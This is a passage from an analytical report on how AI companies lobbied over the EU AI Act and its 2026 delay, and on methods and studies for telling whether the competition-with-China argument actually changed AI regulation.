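Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs who had become Mistral's main lobbyist, was one of the letter's initiators. While in office in 2022, he had said that Europe needed more regulation, even if that meant having different rules from America's. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says that O's shares in Mistral have reportedly earned him €23 million. The release of ChatGPT between his 2022 statement and the letter may have changed his mind, but his new position also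 suited Mistral.

Mistral had remarkable access to policymakers for a company founded in April 2023 with 22 employees. Within about two months, its representatives had met the head of the Commission's digital department. Mistral and another French startup, Dust, also dined with President Emmanuel Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that the highest level of the state had made an announcement based on something he had said the week before. In Germany, the developer Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November. Its lobbying papers, obtained by the watchdog LobbyControl, argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the models themselves. The German government took up the same point, though it may not have needed much persuading, since it already liked the act's focus on uses.

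Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the threat within days. The heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft all visited European leaders, and Google's Sundar Pichai met three commissioners in one day. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) calculated that industry accounted for 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year. By March 2024 the group gave the figure as 78%. Both shares are high, but meeting counts don't show what the companies asked for or whether anyone agreed with them.

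In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed Parliament's approach. Their joint paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). The codes would bind only developers that chose to sign them, as The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains, and there would be no penalties at first. The three governments opposed statutory duties on foundation models because they considered such norms untested, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reports.

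Negotiators settled the matter that December in a session of about 36 hours. They dropped most of the duties Parliament had wanted for every general-purpose model, including the fundamental rights checks, but kept transparency rules. They put heavier duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold California later chose for SB 53. These duties include testing for serious risks and reporting incidents.

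The three governments had asked for codes without penalties, but the final act contains binding duties that the Commission can enforce with fines, so Corporate Europe Observatory overstates the result when it describes it as a major victory for Big Tech. By the group's own account, GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold at the time, so the heaviest duties fell first on an American company. This answered much of the complaint about catching up. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the final act "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's Jonas Andrulis said it was fine. But the relief is temporary, because a European company that trains models as large as the leaders' will cross the threshold too.

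In February 2024, two months after the deal, Microsoft announced that it would invest €15 million in Mistral and distribute the company's models on its servers. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the two companies had been preparing the partnership during the negotiations. People involved in the talks had noticed that American companies lobbied less toward the end, when Mistral was making their case. Nobody has shown that Mistral acted for Microsoft, and few companies can supply the computing power a startup like Mistral needs. But the partnership weakened the claim that lighter rules would give Europe an AI industry independent of America.

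### The call to stop the clock

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that the European Commission had requested. He blamed Europe's weak growth on many things, including expensive energy, too little investment and the EU's digital rules. EU leaders took up the report and in November called for a "simplification revolution". The Commission followed with ten packages of amendments to existing laws, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The packages covered subjects such as farming, chemicals and defense, so the EU would have had a simplification program even if no AI company had lobbied for one.

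On June 30, 2025, shortly before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect, dozens of startups and investors asked the EU to pause the Act's rollout and warned that startups could leave Europe. Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) reported that they called the existing schedule a "rushed ticking time bomb". Three days later, larger companies sent the Commission a letter with the subject line "Stop the Clock", asking for a two-year delay to the rules on both general-purpose models and high-risk systems.

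RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* lists 50 companies and associations that signed the appeal. A few, such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs, develop models. Most of the others are more likely to use them, including Lufthansa, the supermarket chain Carrefour, the sugar producer Südzucker and the puzzle maker Ravensburger. The signers wrote that unclear and overlapping rules endangered "European champions" and the ability of all industries to use AI "at the scale required by global competition". They accepted the act's principles but said guidelines and standards were not ready.

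Missing standards are a real problem for companies, regardless of how Europe compares with its competitors in AI. The act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and human oversight, and leaves the technical details to European standards bodies. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without one, it has to guess what a regulator will accept, and it may have to redo the work later.

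Civil society groups answered that industry had helped to create the problem it wanted relief from. In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), they pointed to industry's heavy influence on the standards process. This argument has some force against companies that sit on the standards committees, but much less against a company such as a supermarket chain, which isn't on the committees and can't speed up their work.

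American companies also asked for a delay. Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules* names Alphabet and Meta alongside Mistral and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip equipment. On July 4 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, rejected all the requests, saying "there is no stop the clock". The duties on general-purpose models took effect on August 2, as planned. The voluntary code on how developers can meet them had reached the Commission only on July 10, according to King & Spalding's *No stop the clock for the EU AI Act* (2025), so companies had about three weeks to study it.

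### Pressure from Washington

The US government was also pressing the EU to regulate less. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". In the same speech, he said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their militaries. Vance was inviting Europeans to see themselves as on America's side in a race with China, while European companies were warning about falling behind America.

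President Trump threatened tariffs and export controls against countries that regulate American technology companies, weeks after a trade deal that seemed to leave the EU's digital laws alone. AlgorithmWatch's *NGO Letter to von der Leyen on defending digital sovereignty* (2025), sent on September 2, urged the Commission's president to resist. IAPP's *Don't abandon our values* mentions reports that Washington had asked the EU to stop enforcing the AI Act altogether.

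A tariff threat differs from the race argument because a Commission official who thinks the act does no harm to European AI could still delay it to protect car exports. The timing makes this motive plausible, since the Commission refused a pause in July, Trump made his threat in late summer, and the Commission proposed a delay in November. But before the July letter, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had said that she would decide by the end of August whether to pause the rules if standards were late. The standards were late, so the Commission had a reason to delay even without the threat.

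### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Commission published its *Digital Omnibus on AI* on November 19, 2025, and presented the bill as part of a program to strengthen competitiveness and cut regulatory burdens. It justified delaying the high-risk rules on narrower grounds, saying that standards and national authorities were late and that this would create extra costs. Under the proposal, the rules would begin 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028.

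The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, saying that the changes were technical and that there were no options it could meaningfully compare. But Parliament soon found another option, which was to replace the link to standards with fixed dates so that companies would know when the rules began. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed. The final law uses the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, so the rules won't apply any sooner even if the standards are ready early.

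Parliament approved the law on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council adopted it on June 29, and it entered into force on July 27, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. The table lists the reasons given in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Change | New date | Official reason |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as in hiring and policing, start later | December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026 | Missing standards and late national authorities, which would raise compliance costs |
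| Duties for high-risk AI in products, such as toys and medical devices, start later | August 2, 2028, instead of August 2, 2027 | Same |
| Systems already on sale get more time to mark AI-generated content | December 2, 2026, instead of August 2, 2026 | Time to adapt without disrupting the market |
| Companies must support AI training for staff but need not ensure a set level of knowledge | July 27, 2026 | Compliance cost, especially for small firms |
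| Relief for small firms extends to somewhat larger ones | When the duties concerned apply | Compliance cost |
| Machinery comes under its own safety law instead | New AI requirements due by August 2, 2028 | Overlapping rules |
| Standards bodies write joint standards for products covered by several laws | None set | Competitiveness and innovation, along with lower compliance costs |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 | Protection of victims |

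Only one of the preamble's 47 paragraphs mentions competitiveness, and none mentions the United States or China. But Marilena Raouna, a Cypriot minister who spoke for the Council, called the law a decisive step toward "a more competitive European Union". The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) gives legal uncertainty as the reason for the delay. A preamble has to justify a law in case someone challenges it in court, so the drafters had good reason to prefer specific grounds like late standards to a general fear of falling behind.

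The law did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, although the July letter had asked for that too. Those duties took effect in August 2025, and in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers that broke them. Prohibitions on practices such as social scoring had applied since February 2025. The new ban on sexual images and the extended deadline for marking content took effect on December 2, 2026. In early December, only the high-risk duties had yet to apply. The delay therefore did little for frontier developers as such, and mostly helped companies that sell or use AI for sensitive purposes. The amendments also gave the Commission's AI Office wider powers to inspect AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models.

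In *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's proposals, including changes to data protection law, with American companies' lobbying positions and concluded that the companies had influenced them. Such matches show that the companies liked the proposals, but they don't prove influence, because European manufacturers and small firms had asked for some of the same changes. A fuller test would also count the requests that failed, such as the two-year pause for general-purpose models.

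### Whether the act holds Europe back

Some critics think the law changed too little. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments are more cosmetic than real. On this view, a startup that sells hiring software faces nearly the same duties as before, only 16 months later. It may even be worse off in one respect, because it now has to guess whether the EU will move the date again. Companies that prepared for the original deadline have also spent money that competitors who ignored it have so far saved.

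The Center for Data Innovation claimed in 2021 that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Averaged over five years, the €31 billion is about 0.04% of the EU's yearly output. The drop in investment would be serious, but the center counted extra costs on all AI spending, while the act's strictest duties cover only high-risk systems. SOMO notes that large technology companies fund the center, which is a reason to check the estimate rather than dismiss it.

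Timing is the best evidence against blaming the act for Europe's position. Europe had already failed to produce its own large digital platforms before the Commission proposed the act. The AI Now Institute's *Situating the Current Political Moment* also notes this weakness. The duties that companies complain about most have never applied. Laws can discourage investment before they take effect, and investors in 2024 knew what was planned for 2026, but that can't explain why Europe was behind in 2020.

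Other causes are easier to connect to the gap. Draghi found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, which matters a great deal for running a data center. The legal scholar Anu Bradford argued in a 2024 article, *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, that Europe lags because of its fragmented market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty in attracting foreign talent. A French startup expanding to Poland faces a new language and different company and tax laws. The AI Act at least gives it one set of AI rules for 27 countries, and supporters of preemption want similar uniformity in the United States.

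A company can reasonably argue that its government should remove a pointless burden even if energy prices are a bigger one. Clearer standards and fewer duplicate forms would be worth having, but they would not bring Europe close to the United States at the frontier of AI. The Commission expected the Digital Omnibus on AI to save between €297 million and €433 million. Draghi estimated that the EU needed at least €750 billion of additional investment every year, and even the higher savings figure is less than 0.06% of that annual amount.

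## How much of the outcome the argument explains

The European Commission estimated how much money its amendments to the AI Act would save, but nobody has estimated how much companies' warnings that Europe was falling behind contributed to those amendments. There is no such estimate for the American cases either. Companies and investors made the race argument, officials weakened or dropped a rule, and observers often assume that the argument caused the change.

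### Why influence is hard to measure

An argument can accompany a decision without causing it. Two days after Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump saw AI leadership as a contest with China. If the three executives had been asking for lighter rules that week, many people would have credited them with his answer. However, Trump may have picked up the competition argument from the industry in earlier years, and investors such as David Sacks were still making it.

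Legislators can also believe the argument before a company makes it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* treats "AI nationalism" as one of the understandings that recurred in the Senate's hearings in 2023 and 2024. A lobbyist who makes the argument to a senator who already agrees may help her express it better, but he hasn't changed her vote.

Lobbying can also look more effective than it is because lobbyists choose which bills to fight. Suppose a governor is undecided about ten AI bills and certain to sign ten others. Lobbyists fight only the undecided ones, and the governor vetoes five of those. Half of the bills they fought have failed and all the others have passed, so the lobbying looks effective even though the governor might have vetoed the same five without it.

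Anticipation causes the opposite error, because anyone who compares only the first published draft with the final law will miss whatever the drafters gave up beforehand. Senator Wiener's first draft of SB 53, which followed the veto of SB 1047, contained no safety rules for developers, so lobbyists had no shutdown requirement to remove. He may have been avoiding another veto, or waiting for the governor's experts to report. Federal agencies plan ahead in a similar way. In the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Rachel Potter discusses her finding that agencies use their powers strategically to protect themselves from outside pressure.

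### Four tests

Four questions help to separate influence from coincidence:

1. Did the text change, or the rule fail, after someone pressed the argument?
2. Did the decision-maker give the argument as the reason?
3. Do rival explanations fit the decision as well?
4. Did similar pressure fail elsewhere, or on another part of the same decision?

A yes to either of the first two questions is evidence that the argument influenced the outcome, and a yes to either of the last two is evidence against it. None of the questions is decisive. Most bills change before they pass, so the answer to the first will usually be yes. The second depends on politicians being candid, and a politician whose real worry is donors would rather cite competition with China. A yes to the fourth shows only that the argument is not enough by itself, and it could still have tipped a close decision.

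| Decision | Changed after the argument? | Given as the reason? | Do rivals fit as well? | Did similar pressure fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 vetoed, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes: burdens on developers | Yes: SB 53 became law |
| SB 53 weakened, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes: trade secrets, fines | Partly: OpenAI's letter won little |
| RAISE Act weakened, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes: matching California | Yes: SB 53 became law |
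| Moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | No: the Senate removed it | Only by supporters | Not applicable | Yes: it failed here |
| Testing order postponed, May 2026 | Yes | Yes, by Trump | Less well: short notice, agency disputes | Yes: he signed 12 days later |
| Review cut to 30 days, June 2026 | Yes | Not for the cut itself | Partly: companies wanted earlier releases | Yes: officials soon forced Fable 5 offline |
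| EU general-purpose duties narrowed, 2023 | Yes | Not clearly | Yes: Germany preferred rules on uses | Partly: binding duties survived |
| EU high-risk duties delayed, 2026 | Yes | Partly | Yes: late standards | Yes: no pause for general-purpose models |

The postponement in May 2026 is the best evidence that the race argument changed a decision. Trump gave that argument as his reason on the day, and the other explanations fit less well. But the postponement lasted twelve days, which makes it one of the smallest effects in the table.

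The June order looks like a victory for the argument when compared with the May draft, since the review was only a third as long. But any review was a big step from the administration's earlier policy, which makes the order look more like a defeat. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) also describes it as a big step. By the end of the month, officials were proposing to vet AI models, so whatever the companies and investors had gained on May 21 lasted less than six weeks. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the proposal made some in the industry long for Biden-style regulation.

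For the third test, the details of the change matter. California legislators narrowed SB 53 so that developers must report a theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury. Reporting a theft takes little time away from development, and theft is one of the quickest ways for China to catch up. A legislator whose main worry was China would have kept the broader duty. Worries about liability and confidentiality explain the change much better than competition with China does.

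### What studies of lobbying have found

Influence is easier to measure in federal rulemaking than in legislation, because an agency publishes a draft, collects written comments and then publishes a final text. Yackee and Yackee studied rules from 1994 to 2001 and found that only business comments influenced the final rules. They also found that business had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments.

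A more recent study suggests that commenters may not be responsible for every change that follows their comments. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, examined 70,075 comments on 36 rulemakings by the Environmental Protection Agency. They split the proposed rules into separate duties, such as a deadline or a reporting requirement, and used a language model to match comments to duties. The agency revised 69.0% of the duties that five or more commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the rest.

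If the heavily discussed duties would otherwise have changed at the same rate as the rest, the comments account for at most 17.5 of those 69 percentage points, or about a quarter. The true share may be smaller. When Fan and Yao compared duties within the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Most revisions were to duties that no commenter had mentioned. The agency also revised duties about as often when commenters supported them as when they opposed them.

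Other studies disagree about how much public comments influence agencies' rules. *Comments that Count* (2026), a study of corporate governance rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission, found that letters from public companies were more likely to be cited in the final rule and to lead to changes the companies wanted, especially changes that favored management. But Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules found that about two thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to defend themselves in court.

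Love's study of all these rules did not single out AI. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), who summarize that study in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, focused on AI. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and counted the sources each comment cited to find out whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical information, as some theories of regulatory capture predict.

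The comments gave little support to that idea. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from companies. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as companies, which relied mostly on websites. Tran and colleagues point out that this fits poorly with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking".

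Tran and colleagues could not measure whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the 40 proceedings have not led to one. They also did not count how often commenters mentioned China. Companies can also influence policy through the other channels mentioned in Wei and colleagues' interviews. Still, the comments' thin sourcing is consistent with the companies' March 2025 submissions to the White House, which gave no estimate of delay.

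None of these studies is an experiment on real rules. *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2018), a review of the field, notes that most of the quantitative work uses observational data, which makes firm claims about causes difficult. It also distinguishes influence from capture, since business can affect many rules without controlling the agency that writes them.

### The advantage of defending existing policy

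The best evidence on Congress comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009). Baumgartner and colleagues drew a random sample of lobbying organizations, weighted toward the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This gave them 98 issues from 1999 to 2002 that were more typical than the famous fights studies of lobbying often pick. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for about four years.

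Policy was unchanged on almost seven in ten issues after two years and on six in ten after four. Money helped somewhat. The table gives the estimated chance that a side got its way within two years, for a side with few resources compared with its opponents (the 20th percentile) and for one with many (the 80th).

| Side | Few resources | Many resources |
|---|---|---|
| Defending existing policy | 76% | 94% |
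| Seeking change | 17% | 32% |

A poor defender did much better than a rich challenger. One reason money did not matter more is that well-funded campaigns tended to attract well-funded opponents. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a very lopsided contest.

These numbers make the industry's successes in California look less impressive. California had no law on frontier models in 2024, so the opponents of SB 1047 were defending existing policy. The supporters of the moratorium were trying to change existing policy, because states already had AI laws. SB 1047's opponents would therefore be more likely to win than the moratorium's supporters even if nobody had mentioned China. The comparison is rough, since the numbers come from a federal sample and a bill that reaches a governor's desk has already passed the stages where most bills fail.

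The delay to Europe's high-risk duties is harder to explain this way. The AI Act was already law, so the companies that wanted a delay were asking for a change, and they got it. But the European Commission itself proposed the delay, and Baumgartner and colleagues found that policy is much more likely to change when the executive supports the change. Existing policy had an 88% chance of surviving two years when the White House was not pushing for change and a 29% chance when it was, though the 29% estimate rests on only twelve issues.

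An argument that persuades the president may therefore have more effect than one that persuades many members of Congress. This would help explain why a phone call from Sacks could matter so much in May 2026. But the president's support isn't always enough. Trump asked Congress in November 2025 to override state AI laws, and a year later it still had not done so.

### Effects that leave a record and effects that don't

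Blocking a rule prevents all of its protection and usually leaves good evidence, such as a recorded vote or a veto message. But the loss may be temporary. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a law that imposed some of the same duties.

Shortening a rule removes less than dropping it entirely, but outsiders can tell that it was shortened only if they have the earlier text. Someone leaked the May draft of Trump's order. Without that leak, the 30-day review might have looked like the original plan.

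Making a review voluntary can matter more than shortening it. If two of five developers refuse a voluntary review, the government won't test their models whether the review lasts 30 days or 90, and the ones that refuse may be the least careful. The review was voluntary in both Trump's June order and the leaked draft, so if the race argument is the reason, the change was made in an earlier version that the public has never seen.

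The length of a delay is easy to measure, but its cause is hard to establish. Europe's rules for high-risk uses of AI will start 16 months late. If the new date holds, people lose the rules' protection only for those months, but companies now have 16 more months to ask for another delay.

Keeping a rule off the agenda could have the largest effect, but it leaves the least evidence. In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, Yackee (2012) studied part of this effect by surveying 133 people and groups who had commented on 19 transportation rules that the agency had announced it was considering but had not yet drafted. About 40% of those who answered the question had also talked privately with officials. Private contact raised the estimated chance of getting the desired change from 58% to 82%.

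The effect seemed larger for rules that the agencies later withdrew (41 percentage points) than for rules they finished (18 points). The agencies withdrew only seven rules, so Yackee calls this result suggestive. Government bodies, mostly state transportation departments, accounted for 39% of private contacts, and business accounted for 31%.

Yackee could identify abandoned rules because each had begun with a public notice, but senators publish no such notice when they decide not to write a bill. None of the main state laws or the 2026 federal bills would create the kind of licensing agency that Altman suggested in 2023. Legislators may have avoided the idea because of competition with China, the cost, or because nobody knew what a license should require. Defenders of existing policy may not even have had to ask legislators to avoid it, since such groups often don't need to mobilize, according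 to a Cato Institute review of Baumgartner and colleagues' book.

The visible cases therefore probably understate how much influence companies have. We can't tell from them how much of the hidden influence comes from the race argument, and the absence of a bill is not evidence that a warning about China prevented it.

### When the argument improves a rule

Changes made under industry pressure can improve a rule, because legislators and regulators often don't know what it will cost until the people who must follow it complain. Tai (2019) argues that regulators can draw out this information by starting with a draft that is stricter than the policy they want. In three American cases, two involving financial regulators and one a 1984 law on hazardous waste, a stricter starting point drew more information from the industry and left the final policy further from what the industry preferred. A legislator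 who softens a bill before anyone complains may lose both benefits.

The race argument points to a real drawback when a rule would delay the next model. Relaxing such a rule is an improvement if it saves a lot of time and gives up little protection. Cutting the White House review from 90 days to 30 may be an example. British and American testers published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities a week after its launch, so a month is probably enough for a useful check of that kind, though not for a thorough one. But the cut did little for the American lead, because companies could keep training models during the review.

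The competition argument does not explain why legislators removed the audits from SB 53. The audits would not have delayed any release, so removing them did nothing to keep the United States ahead, though legislators may have had other reasons.

Developers could help legislators judge other changes by saying in a public comment how many days their own tests take. Disclosing this would not reveal how a model works.
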